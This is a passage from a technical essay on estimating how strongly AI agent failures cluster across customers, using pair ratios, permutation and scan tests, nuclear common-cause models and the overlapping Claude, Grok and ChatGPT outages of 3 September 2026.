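and the pair ratio is 135/17.9 = 7.5. Two customers failed on the same day seven and a half times as often as independence would predict.

The two measures contain nearly the same information. If m is the mean number of failures per day and R is the pair ratio, the dispersion index is approximately 1 + m(R − 1), here 1 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 4.9. The index is a poor basis for comparing providers because it depends on m. Analysing a random half of these customers would reduce m to 0.3 and the index to about 3, although the customers would be linked exactly as before. The pair ratio would stay about the same on average.

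The pair ratio depends on the window length, so it can't be interpreted unless that length is known. In weekly windows, chance would produce about 125 pairs instead of 18. The excess of 117 pairs would remain, because customers that fail on the same day also fail in the same week, but the ratio would drop to about 1.9.

Nearly all the evidence of clustering comes from three days, which supply 129 of the 135 pairs. The other 97 days have 33 failures, a dispersion index of 1.03 and 6 pairs against 5.6 expected, so customers' failures look independent on those days. Splitting the data this way describes the pattern well, as mostly unrelated failures with a few large bursts, but it isn't a test because the worst days were chosen after seeing them. The summary is also fragile, since the index would have been around half as large if the study had ended a day before the burst of 14.

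### When customers use the agent less at weekends

The calculation above assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail on any day. But agents that do office work have fewer opportunities to fail on Sundays, and this alone makes failures bunch on weekdays.

Suppose that use is 1.3 times the average on weekdays and 0.25 times the average at weekends, and that failures are independent but proportional to use. Both customers in a pair are then more likely to fail on weekdays. Their chance of failing together is proportional to the square of the day's use, which averages

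(5 × 1.3² + 2 × 0.25²)/7 = 1.225

Weekends alone therefore produce a pair ratio of about 1.2, even when customers' failures are independent. Accounting for this pattern among the 200 customers raises the expected number of pairs from 17.9 to 21.9 and lowers the pair ratio from 7.5 to 6.2, so most of the clustering remains.

With 200 customers, the weekend pattern raises the dispersion index only from 1 to about 1.13. For a provider with 20,000 customers and the same failure rate, m is 60, so the index would be 1 + 60 × 0.225, or about 14.5. Someone who saw that number without knowing about the weekend pattern would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the agent had a serious shared fault.

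The remedy is to calculate each day's expected failures from that day's exposure. This assumes that failures rise in proportion to use, which may be wrong when heavy use overloads the system. Wu attributes 19 per cent of model-provider disruptions with a stated cause to capacity overload. If an overload causes failures for many customers on a busy day, adjusting for use removes part of the real correlation between their failures. It is best to report the pair ratio with and without the adjustment.

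### Shifting each customer's history in time

A permutation test uses the data itself to estimate how many same-day pairs chance would produce, so it needs no formula. The analyst shifts each customer's 100-day history along the calendar by a random number of days, keeping the days in order and wrapping any that run past the end back to the start. Each customer gets its own random shift, because shifting all of them equally would leave every joint failure in place. The analyst then counts the same-day pairs again and repeats the procedure until there are, say, 999 shifted data sets. If r of them have at least as many pairs as the real data, the p-value is (r + 1)/1,000. This is approximately the probability of getting at least that many pairs if the customers were independent.

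If the 60 failures in the example belong to 60 different customers, the shifted data sets will average 17.7 pairs, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The observed 135 pairs are about 28 standard deviations above that average. In practice, no shifted data set will reach 135, so the p-value will be 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 shifts.

Here, simply shuffling the 60 failures would work just as well. Shifting matters when customers have runs of failures, as when a customer sets a permission wrongly and may fail every day until someone notices. Two unrelated five-day runs rarely overlap, but when they do, they can create five same-day pairs at once. Shifting keeps each run intact, while shuffling individual days would break up the runs and make such overlaps look less likely than they are.

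*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) shows that ordinary tests can find links between unrelated series when each series tends to stay in its current state. In 1,000 simulated pairs of such series, each 300 steps long, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables, usually indicated a link. Harris's shift test did so in only 10 pairs, and when he added a real link, it detected the link in 869 of 1,000. The shift test compares the middle part of one series with shifted parts of the other, without wrapping the series around. Guaranteeing its error rate requires a stricter threshold than simple ranking suggests. Harris also warns against testing a link on the data used to choose the measure of association.

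The test pools all pairs of customers into one count because 100 days of data are too few to identify linked pairs by testing each one separately. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) points out that when a test uses every circular shift, the p-value can be no smaller than one divided by the length of the series, which is 0.01 here. With 19,900 pairs, about 1,000 would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this would be far below 0.01.

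Shifting also assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern of failures stays the same over time. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that time-shifting limits false positives under this condition, even when a series depends on its own past. Agent failure data often don't meet this condition. If a provider halves the failure rate on day 50, shifting moves failures from the bad period into the good one, and the real data will look clustered by comparison. Shifting within shorter blocks, such as four weeks, reduces this error. Shifting only by whole weeks preserves the weekly pattern, because each failure stays on the same day of the week. This requires trimming the 100 days to 98 and leaves 14 possible positions for each customer, which is plenty when 200 customers are shifted independently.

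### Searching for the burst

Liang and colleagues distinguish between asking whether two series are linked overall and asking whether something real happened at a particular time. The pair count tests for an overall link, but a provider investigating a suspected bad update is asking the second question, usually without knowing when the trouble began or how long it lasted.

Searching the data for the worst stretch can make chance clusters look significant. Suppose an analyst finds seven failures over four consecutive days, where 2.4 would be expected. The probability of seven or more is about 1.2 per cent for four days chosen in advance, but 100 days contain 97 overlapping four-day stretches, so an average of about 1.1 of them would have seven or more failures by chance.

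A scan statistic corrects for the search. It moves a window along the calendar, tries every permitted length and gives each position a score. In the version that Kulldorff and colleagues use, a window with c observed and μ expected failures, out of C in total, has the score

(c/μ)^c × [(C − c)/(C − μ)]^(C − c)

provided that c exceeds μ. The score puts short and long windows on one scale. Its natural logarithm is 32.3 for the day with 14 failures, 6.4 for the day with five and 3.1 for the hypothetical four-day stretch. The analyst records the highest score in the real data, generates 999 data sets in which the same failures fall at random in proportion to use, and runs the identical search on each. The real maximum is significant at the 5 per cent level if it ranks among the top 50 of the 1,000. Since the simulated data sets had just as many chances to produce a high score, no further correction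 is necessary. With windows of one to seven days, each search covers 679 windows.

In the example, the days with 8 and 14 failures would pass any such test. The day with five is less clear. Considering only one-day windows, the chance of at least one day with five or more failures in 100 days is about 4 per cent if use is constant and about 9 per cent with the weekday pattern. But the two larger bursts inflate the average used for both figures. Without those two days, the mean falls to 0.39 failures a day, and the chance is about 1 per cent even with the weekday pattern. The third burst is therefore probably real, but an analyst should say that this depends on the baseline.

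A bad baseline can invalidate the analysis. Kulldorff and colleagues tried using the count from the same day of the previous week as the expected number of cases. On the New York data, this produced at least one "statistically significant" outbreak on each of 365 days, because the previous week's count also varies by chance.

Their own method looks for clusters in space and time together. It needs no population figures because it calculates the expected number of cases for each neighbourhood and day from that neighbourhood's share of all cases and the day's total. On 9 February 2002 it would have flagged 17 postcode areas that had 63 diarrhoea cases in two days when 34.7 were expected, just before a citywide rise that laboratories linked to rotavirus. The same method could catch a faulty update that has reached only some customers if hosting regions or model versions took the place of neighbourhoods.

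The space-time permutation scan would miss a fault that hits all regions at once. If 14 failures in a day are spread over the regions in the usual proportions, the expected counts for that day also add up to 14, so nothing stands out. Kulldorff and colleagues say that their method complements purely temporal ones. For AI agents, the main worry is a failure that affects all customers together, so the purely temporal scan should come first.

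### Whether a burst follows shared components

Ford and colleagues also developed a score for how concentrated a burst is in one part of a system, and applied it to racks, the cabinets that hold machines. The score is the number of pairs of failed nodes in the same rack. If a burst affects k₁ nodes in one rack, k₂ in another and so on, the score is the sum of kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2. A burst of five nodes scores 6 if they are split 4 and 1 between racks, and 1 if they are split 2, 1, 1 and 1.

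Larger bursts score higher whatever their cause, so Ford and colleagues compared each burst with bursts of the same size hitting randomly chosen nodes. A burst's *rack affinity* is the probability that such a random burst would have a lower score, plus half the probability of a tie. It averages 0.5 for random bursts and approaches 1 for concentrated ones. Every burst of more than 20 nodes had an affinity above 0.7, and every burst of more than 40 had at least 0.9.

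The score is easy to apply to agents. If the 200 customers were spread evenly over four hosting regions, 14 customers chosen at random would have an average score of about 22. A burst with 11 customers in one region and one in each of the others would score 55. An analyst can calculate the same score for model versions or tools, but each additional component adds a test, so the analyst must correct for multiple testing.

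A high rack-affinity score doesn't identify the cause of a burst. Ford and colleagues warn that some bursts with high scores had nothing to do with a rack's power or network. New software, for instance, may reach machines in an order that loosely follows the racks. Whatever their cause, the bursts made data more likely to become unavailable. In the paper's model, data stored in three copies become unavailable after an average of 1.35 billion days if nodes fail independently, but after 6.8 million days with the correlation Google observed, about 200 times sooner.

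### Outages at public language-model services

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest published analysis to a clustering test for AI services. It uses everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on their status pages up to 31 August 2024. The data cover eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software calls the models. The results show what real failure records look like, but they give no estimate of ρ for customers of an agent, because the units are services rather than customers and the failures are outages and other disruptions.

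The incident times come from the providers and can be late. On 10 April 2024, user complaints about ChatGPT began rising at around 17:30, and OpenAI reported that it started investigating at 17:56. A delay like this is harmless with daily windows but would matter with a gap of two minutes.

OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly more incidents on weekdays than on weekends, while Character.AI, which people use mainly for leisure, had fewer on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Incidents at all three providers peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Weekly incident counts were correlated with those of earlier weeks, up to 12 weeks back for OpenAI and 7 for Anthropic. A test that treats all days as interchangeable would therefore find clustering in these records even if the services were not linked.

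Chu and colleagues then counted the days on which two services both had an outage, and give the probability that one service is out when another is. They provide no chance baseline. The formula printed in the paper does contain the pair ratio, P(A and B)/[P(A)P(B)], but wrongly equates it with the conditional probability, which is what the results show. A baseline is easy to add from the paper's availability figures, by multiplying one service's outage days by the share of all days on which the other had an outage:

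| Services | Days with an outage at both | Expected if independent | Pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Anthropic's API | 24 | 1.7 | 14 |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 31 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Claude and ChatGPT | 7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude and OpenAI's API | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Within each company the link is clear, and weekends could explain only a small part of it. The incident reports are consistent with this, as 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services and 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four.

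Chu and colleagues see no correlation between companies and suggest that users can keep one provider's service as a backup for the other's, but the data include too few shared outage days to establish a link or rule one out. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's outage days, or 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of all days. If the two were independent, the probability of seven or more shared days would be about 4 per cent. However, this pair has one of the two highest ratios among the 12 pairs between the companies, and with that many pairs, a high ratio is more likely to appear by chance. The other is ChatGPT and Anthropic's Console, a web interface to its models. They also shared seven days, but Console was out on almost the same days as Claude, so this pair adds little evidence. Both companies have more outages on weekdays, which raises the ratios somewhat. ChatGPT's records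 also begin five months before Claude's, so the figures cover different periods.

The advice about backups may still be sound. ChatGPT had no outage on 22 of Claude's 29 outage days, and two outages on the same day don't necessarily overlap. Half of the incidents at each service ended within about 75 minutes, so a customer able to switch between them might have lost little time even on the seven days when both had outages.

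## Turning clustering into an estimate, and how much data it takes

The variance formula connects ρ to the spread of the daily failure counts, so an analyst who has measured the spread can solve for ρ. The 200 invented customers, whose failures clustered on three of 100 days, had a variance of 2.97. Independent customers with the same failure probability, 0.003 a day, would have a variance of 200 × 0.003 × 0.997 = 0.598. The formula then gives

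1 + 199ρ = 2.97/0.598 = 4.96

and ρ is about 0.020.

Counting pairs gives the same ρ and makes it easier to interpret. The data contain 117 more same-day pairs of failures than expected by chance. Each pair involves two failures, so each of the 60 failures was accompanied by an average of 2 × 117/60 = 3.9 more failures on the same day than expected among the other 199 customers. Dividing 3.9 by 199 gives ρ = 0.020. The weekday pattern explains about four of the extra pairs, and allowing for it lowers ρ only to 0.019.

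### One day supplies most of the estimate

Without the day on which 14 customers failed, the same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.007 instead of 0.020. That one day in 100 therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the estimate, and reporting 0.020 without an interval would hide this.

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The analyst draws 100 days at random from the 100 observed, allowing repeats, calculates ρ for the new set, and does the same a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval, which here runs from about 0 to 0.035. The worst day is missing from 37 per cent of the redrawn sets and appears more than once in another 26 per cent.

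The analyst must draw whole days. Drawing single customer-days would scatter the joint failures and bring ρ close to zero. Drawing customers with their complete histories would put the worst day into every set, as if such a day were certain to happen. If a fault can last several days, as the Claude Code prompt change did, the analyst should draw blocks of a week or more.

The upper limit of 0.035 is still too low to rely on. The bootstrap redraws only days already in the record, so it measures how much the estimate depends on those days but can't account for a day worse than any of them.

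More customers would improve the estimate only a little, because with 20,000 customers instead of 200 the record would still contain only three bad days. Precision depends mainly on the number of separate bursts, and so on the length of the record. In the example, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about half the estimate. It shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so reducing it to a fifth of the estimate would take about 600 days and reducing it to a tenth about six and a half years, even if bursts kept coming at the same rate and never grew. The number of bursts behind a published ρ is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the number of customers.

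### The beta-binomial model

The calculation so far uses only the mean and variance of the daily counts. The beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution. It assumes that all customers have the same failure probability on a given day, that this probability changes from day to day, and that customers fail independently once the day's probability is set. The daily probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Then

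p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

For p = 0.003 and ρ = 0.020, a is 0.147 and b is 48.85, so the failure probability is almost zero on most days and several per cent on a few days.

| Customers failing on a day | Days observed | Days expected from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 78.6 |
| 1 | 21 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 3.7 |

The model predicts about the right number of large bursts, but too few days with a single failure and too many with three or four. It assumes that days range continuously from good to bad, which these data don't show.

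Because of this misfit, the estimate depends on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the full set of daily counts most probable. It gives a ρ of about 0.01, half the earlier figure, because it fits the many ordinary days better and the few extreme ones worse. Two analysts could correctly calculate estimates that differ by a factor of two from the same data, so a report should include the method used and a table like the one above.

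### The beta factor

The *beta factor* is the share of all individual failures that belong to common-cause events. If an analyst judges that the failures on each of the three worst days had a common cause, the beta factor is (5 + 8 + 14)/60 = 27/60, or 0.45. That is slightly high, since about one of those 27 failures would probably have happened anyway. If the analyst excludes the day with five failures because it could be a coincidence, the beta factor drops to 22/60, or 0.37.

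The beta factor is easier to explain to a manager than ρ, and a provider can use it to estimate how many failures it could prevent by eliminating common causes. But unlike ρ, it requires a judgement about each burst, and it doesn't measure how many customers an event hits.

Engineers who use the original beta-factor model fill this gap by assuming that all components in the group fail whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of reliability-software documentation. That may be reasonable for two pumps, but for the 200 customers it would mean that all of them fail together with a probability of 0.45 × 0.003 a day, or about once every two years. ρ would then be about 0.45 instead of 0.020. In the data, no event hit more than 14 customers.

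When every common-cause event hits the same share s of customers, ρ is roughly β × s. In the example, β is 0.45 and the average burst hit nine customers, or 4.5 per cent, so ρ is about 0.45 × 0.045 = 0.020. The beta factor can therefore be large while ρ is small, if each event reaches only a small share of customers.

### Alpha factors and impact vectors

Nuclear safety analysts mostly use a more detailed model. For a group of m components, the alpha factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail from the same cause:

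α_k = n_k/(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events that disabled exactly k components. If the 33 failures on the ordinary days of the example were separate events, the record has 36 events, of which 33 disabled one customer each and the other three disabled 5, 8 and 14 customers. So α₁ is 0.92, and α₅, α₈ and α₁₄ are 0.028 each. Common causes account for 8 per cent of events but 45 per cent of failures, and these percentages are easy to confuse when comparing sources.

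Analysts often can't tell how many components a single cause disabled, so they use an *impact vector* to give a weight to each possible number. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives examples for a group of three. The vector [0, 0, 1] means that all three certainly failed from one cause, and [0, 1, 0] means that two did. If the components were degraded but still partly working, the vector might be [0.81, 0.18, 0.01], which corresponds to one component having certainly failed and each of the others having a one-in-ten chance of having failed. The analyst also considers how close in time the failures were and how likely they were to share a cause. Adding the vectors of all events gives the counts n_k, which needn't be whole numbers.

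For the worst day in the example, an analyst might put a weight of 0.7 on one update having disabled all 14 customers, 0.2 on the update having disabled 12 while the other two failed by coincidence, and 0.1 on 14 unrelated failures. The day then adds 0.7 to n₁₄, 0.2 to n₁₂ and 1.8 to n₁, and the expected number of common-cause failures falls from 14 to 12.2. Using weights is better than forcing a yes or no on whether the failures shared a cause, especially for faults that make an agent worse without stopping it. The weights are still opinions, so a provider should publish them.

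The alpha-factor model doesn't scale well to a large customer base. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate factors for groups of up to eight components, but a provider with 200 customers would have to estimate 200 factors from 36 events. It would have to group the events into a few bands by the number of customers affected, such as one customer, up to 5 per cent of customers, 5 to 25 per cent, and more than 25 per cent.

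### What the nuclear data contain

The NRC's database is probably the best example of what a long effort to record joint failures can achieve. From 1997 to 2020 it has 405 common-cause events from US commercial nuclear plants, and in 69 of them every component in the group failed completely, at about the same time and clearly from one cause. The number has fallen sharply:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete events | Complete events as a share |
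|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 15% |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 22% |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 18% |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 11% |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 15% |

For a typical pair of components, Ma and Kvarfordt's general estimate of α₂ is 0.02, so about one failure event in 50 disables both. It was 0.04 in data from 1991 to 2005. For a group of three, about one event in 200 disables all of them. The estimates vary widely by component. For motor-driven pumps failing to start, α₂ is 0.011, based on about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events in 15 years. The highest value, 0.15, is for extreme conditions clogging the travelling screens that filter incoming water. Screens that filter the same water are likely to clog together.

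There are good reasons not to use these values as a first guess for agents. They describe components within one reactor unit, which are more like several agent copies at one customer than copies at different customers. Some safety models do use them for joint failures across units, but *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports concern that this overstates the risk, because equipment in different units probably has weaker links. The database also excludes failures that start outside the component, such as a lost power supply, which for agents would be like leaving out hosting outages.

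Ma and colleagues recommend that when one digital control system can disable several pieces of equipment, the risk model should include that link explicitly instead of estimating it through a common-cause parameter. The same approach would work for agents. If all customers depend on one data centre, the provider can use the data centre's own outage record, which is much longer than the agent's, and use ρ only for dependencies it doesn't know about.

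A correction to the NRC report shows how much the estimate depends on which units an analyst includes. The 2020 estimates for turbine-driven pumps in one backup cooling system included data from plants with only one such pump. A lone pump can't fail jointly with another, but its failures were counted as independent, and α₂ came out at 0.0057. Only five plants had two or more of these pumps. With the other plants removed, no failures were left and α₂ rose to 0.0205, the general estimate the method uses when it has no data. An analyst who includes customers on a separate model version and separate hosting makes the same kind of error, because their failures could not have been shared with anyone else's.

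### The same ρ with very different worst days

Because ρ doesn't fix the worst day, the estimate of 0.020 fits very different futures. Suppose that common-cause events each hit a random share s of customers and that all other failures are independent. The number of events per day that produces a given ρ is then

ρp(1 − p)/s²

Because of the square, an event that hits ten times as many customers needs to happen only a hundredth as often. For p = 0.003 and ρ = 0.020, all of these are possible:

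| Customers hit by each event | How often it happens | Share of all failures due to such events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 8.7 times a year | 40% |
| 20 of 200 | 2.2 times a year | 20% |
| 100 of 200 | once in 11 years | 4% |
| All 200 | once in 46 years | 2% |

A provider in the first row has recurring minor failures that its support staff could handle. In the last row, the service usually runs without trouble but will one day fail for everyone. The beta-binomial model with the same p and ρ gives another possibility, in which a day when all 200 fail is so unlikely that it would never happen in practice.

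### Modelling the size of bursts

Choosing between these possibilities requires an estimate of how often bursts of each size occur. Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, did this for three networks of computers: about 277 machines in the PlanetLab research network, 130 public web servers and a testbed of about 30 machines. They found that the probability of a failure event fell steeply with its size up to a point (about ten machines in PlanetLab) and then much more slowly. They therefore combined two declining curves:

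P(i machines fail) = (1 − w)c₁r₁^i + w c₂r₂^i

The constants c₁ and c₂ make each curve add up to 1. For the web servers, w was 0.0012, r₁ was 0.4 and r₂ was 0.98. On the first curve, each extra machine makes an event 60 per cent less likely. On the second, each extra machine makes it 2 per cent less likely. The second curve accounts for about one event in 800, and nearly a third of its events disable 50 or more of the 130 servers. Nath and colleagues suspect that local bugs and network faults cause the small events, and that attacks, human interference and failures of large internet providers cause the big ones, but they admit that their evidence is anecdotal.

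The rare, large events mattered most. In a simulation that split data into 32 fragments, any 16 of which could restore it, the data were unavailable 0.03 per cent of the time, and removing every small event from the record did not change that figure.

Assuming a single burst size instead led to serious errors. In a system where any six fragments could restore the data, nine fragments were enough for 99.9 per cent availability, but a cautious single-size model estimated that 31 were needed. With a less cautious setting, the model predicted 99.99999 per cent availability from 32 fragments, but the system achieved only slightly better than 99.999 per cent. Correlation could also reverse the ranking of two designs. Sixteen fragments, any eight of which could restore the data, were much safer than four full copies when failures were independent, but much less safe under the failures that actually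 happened. A customer who assumes independent failures when comparing backup arrangements for an agent could rank them wrongly in the same way.

The approach has limits, some of which Nath and colleagues acknowledge. Their records were too short to show events with a probability below about one in 100,000 per observation. The model treats the affected machines as a random set, so it can't be used to predict which customers will fail together. Failure history helped predict which machines would fail together in small events, but not in the large, damaging ones. However, the fitted curves stabilized within four months, and a model fitted to 2003 data described the 2004 failures well.

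Four months of data would rarely be enough for an agent provider. In the 200-customer example, the second curve would be fitted to only three events, and changing one of them would alter the predicted tail. With so little data, it is more honest to calculate the worst day under several burst-size curves that all fit the record and publish the range. The upper end of that range still depends on which curves the analyst includes.

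### Short records usually make correlation look too low

Banks have studied a similar problem for decades. They need to know how strongly borrowers' defaults are correlated, but they have only one default rate per year for each class of borrower. In *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, Gordy and Heitfield (2010) found that the most common estimators, which either match the mean and variance or use maximum likelihood, had large biases in realistic sample sizes unless the analyst imposed further assumptions.

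The bias gets worse when bad years follow one another. *Moment Estimators for Autocorrelated Time Series and their Application to Default Correlations* (Frei and Wunsch, 2018) shows that the usual moment estimators then give systematically low results. For companies rated B by Standard & Poor's, the correlation between one year's default rate and the next was 0.465 from 1981 to 2016. If each year depends only on the previous one, those 36 years give about as much information on the average default rate as 13 independent years. Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI service failures, with weekly incident counts correlated over as many as 12 weeks.

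Frei and Wunsch partly correct the bias by adding terms for the length of the record and for the correlation between periods. These terms remove much of the bias and disappear as the record gets longer. Gordy and Heitfield made their estimates much more precise by assuming relationships between the correlations in different rating classes. A provider could similarly assume that ρ is the same in all its hosting regions. That would make the estimate steadier, but it would hide the difference if one region were more fragile than the others.

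Correlations in this literature are usually on a different scale from ρ. They describe how the values of borrowers' assets move together, and a borrower defaults when that hidden value falls below a threshold. For a failure probability of 0.003, a hidden correlation of about 0.27 corresponds to a ρ of 0.020, so using a bank's figure in the formulas for agents would overstate the correlation more than tenfold.

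No correction can restore an event that isn't in the record. In the example, adding a failure that hits all 200 customers together once every 46 years would double the true ρ to about 0.04, but a 100-day record would have a 99.4 per cent chance of missing it.

### What a quiet year proves

If a provider has run for a year without a fleet-wide failure, meaning one that hits every customer, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of such failures is still about three a year. This assumes the failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), which is 5 per cent when λ is 3.0.

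The limit barely constrains ρ. If the 200 customers kept their ordinary failure probability of 0.003 a day and also had three fleet-wide failures a year, ρ would be about 0.73, so a year without a fleet-wide failure is compatible with any ρ from zero to about 0.73. Showing, at the same confidence, that fleet-wide failures average less than one every ten years would take 30 years without one.

The provider can't shorten this by counting customers. Observing two hundred customers for a year gives 200 customer-years of evidence about individual failures, but only one year of evidence about events that hit everyone. Ten unconnected providers that each went a year without such an event would supply ten years of evidence if their fleet-wide rates are about equal, which is one good argument for sharing data across companies.

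Prior knowledge can justify a lower figure, but the figure then depends mostly on the prior. In the NRC's method, the general estimate for pairs of components carries about as much weight as 23 observed failure events. The turbine-driven pumps had fewer data than that, so their α₂ repeated the general value. Nobody has an equivalent general value for agents yet, and a provider that claims a low fleet-wide rate after one quiet year should say which assumption produced it.

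### When the provider replaces the model

The limit of three a year also assumes that the agent stayed the same throughout. If the provider replaced the model every three months and only the current version's record counts, the limit is 12 a year. Providers update their agents so often that an analyst who treated each version separately would never have enough data on any of them, so analysts are under strong pressure to pool data across versions.

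The main argument for pooling is that many common causes have little to do with the model. Hosting, shared tools and the release process usually stay the same when the model changes, and all three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the software around the models. If the provider keeps releasing updates in the same way, its past bursts are relevant to its next version.

The NRC's experience supports some caution. Its analysts have repeatedly discarded old data because common-cause events had become less frequent, moving the start of the record from 1985 to 1991, then to 1997 and then to 2006. If they had kept all the data, the estimates would have described plants as they used to be. But the latest change left many component types with no common-cause events and at most one independent failure, so Ma and Kvarfordt removed those types from the report. Ma and colleagues now say that the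 shortage of events may require a new method.

Pooling can also create spurious correlation. Suppose one version fails on 2 per cent of customer-days for 50 days, its successor fails on 0.2 per cent for the next 50, and customers fail independently throughout. Treating the 100 days as one record gives a ρ of about 0.007, because all customers had more failures in the first half. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the expected number of pairs for each version separately and adding up only the observed pairs in excess of it.

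A provider can use data from older versions as a prior with limited weight, so that their influence fades as the new version builds up its own record. It also makes sense to pool some types of failure across versions and not others. A provider can pool hosting outages across several models, but probably should not pool unwanted deletions, because a new model may respond differently to the same request. In the nuclear data, the general values for strainers are two to three times higher than those for all components together, while the values for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower, so pooling everything would have given estimates too low for strainers and too high for pumps and generators. Before relying on a pooled estimate, a provider should check whether data from the older versions would have predicted the bursts seen in the latest one.

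### Using minor failures to predict severe ones

Small bursts are much more common than large ones, and a provider could use them to estimate how often large ones happen. The NRC's figures give this some support. Between 1997–2001 and 2017–2020, common-cause events fell from about 33 a year to about three, but the share that were complete stayed between 11 and 22 per cent. Multiplying the number of all events by a constant 17 per cent would have predicted the number of complete ones fairly well in every period.

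In the same data, minor events predicted the number of complete failures well, but not their causes or the components affected. Design problems caused the most common-cause events overall, but environmental conditions caused the largest number of complete failures. Safety relief valves had the most events overall, but complete failures were most common in strainers and motor-driven pumps. The method would have done worse on the computer networks that Nath and colleagues studied, where extrapolating from the steep curve of small failures would have predicted almost no large ones.

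"Complete" in the nuclear data also refers to how many components failed, not how much harm resulted. An agent failure can be widespread but mild, such as a fault that briefly slows every customer's agent, or limited but severe, such as a deleted database at one customer. A provider could reasonably use bursts that hit 5 per cent of customers to estimate the frequency of bursts that hit 20 per cent, if both have the same kind of cause. Timeouts are a much poorer guide to how often deletions hit several customers at once. For harmful actions, the provider would do better to count near misses of the same kind, such as deletions that a safeguard blocked, and to check over time how often blocked and successful deletions occur at the same customers on the same days.

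## Telling a common cause from contagion and coincidence

An estimate of ρ shows how strongly failures are linked but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. On the morning of 3 September 2026, California time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. If a failure at one data centre brought down two of them, a customer should choose a backup that runs somewhere else. If users leaving one service overloaded the next, the backup needs spare capacity. If the timing was a coincidence, the customer's existing arrangements may be good enough.

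### The outages of 3 September 2026

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | One Claude model, Sonnet 5, has a short outage of its own |
| 13:26 | Anthropic reports errors on several other Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to block some users from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex |
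| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but a second period of errors follows |
| 15:25 | Only two Claude models still have errors |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok is back |

The times of the main Claude outage come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices. Those of the Sonnet 5 outage come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, and the ChatGPT times come from the same article and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Other accounts differ slightly; for example, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the first Claude errors at 13:23. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for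 93 minutes, the time from 14:43 to 16:16. If ChatGPT worked normally for a while after 15:17, the real overlap was shorter.

Each company gave a brief explanation. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok (many sources still call it xAI), blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI blamed the routing error.

There is fairly good evidence that the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic agreed earlier in the year to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The two outages began within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", though Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes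 that the company didn't name them and that Anthropic hadn't said whether its outage was related.

Some details fit less well. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, although Anthropic also uses other suppliers and might have moved its traffic to them. The Sonnet 5 outage came almost an hour before Grok's, so at least some of Anthropic's trouble that morning may have had another source. Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different incident on 28 August, but it did not do so this time. A Memphis failure is still the most likely explanation for Claude's outage, but that is an inference from a contract and the timing of the outages.

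The evidence that users moving from Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT is much weaker. ITPro found the idea only in posts on X. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and its other incident reports distinguish these from capacity shortages. On 30 July 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) attributed failed ChatGPT conversations to insufficient capacity and restored service by adding more.

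However, a routing error and an overload can occur together. OpenAI said that on 14 July a routing change sent too much ChatGPT traffic to too few servers, which then failed under the load. Extra users arriving from Claude could make such an error worse. The number of requests ChatGPT received between 13:30 and 14:43 would show whether new arrivals contributed to an overload, since requests would have had to rise before the failure. OpenAI has marked the September incident as having a write-up, which is the first place to look for that number.

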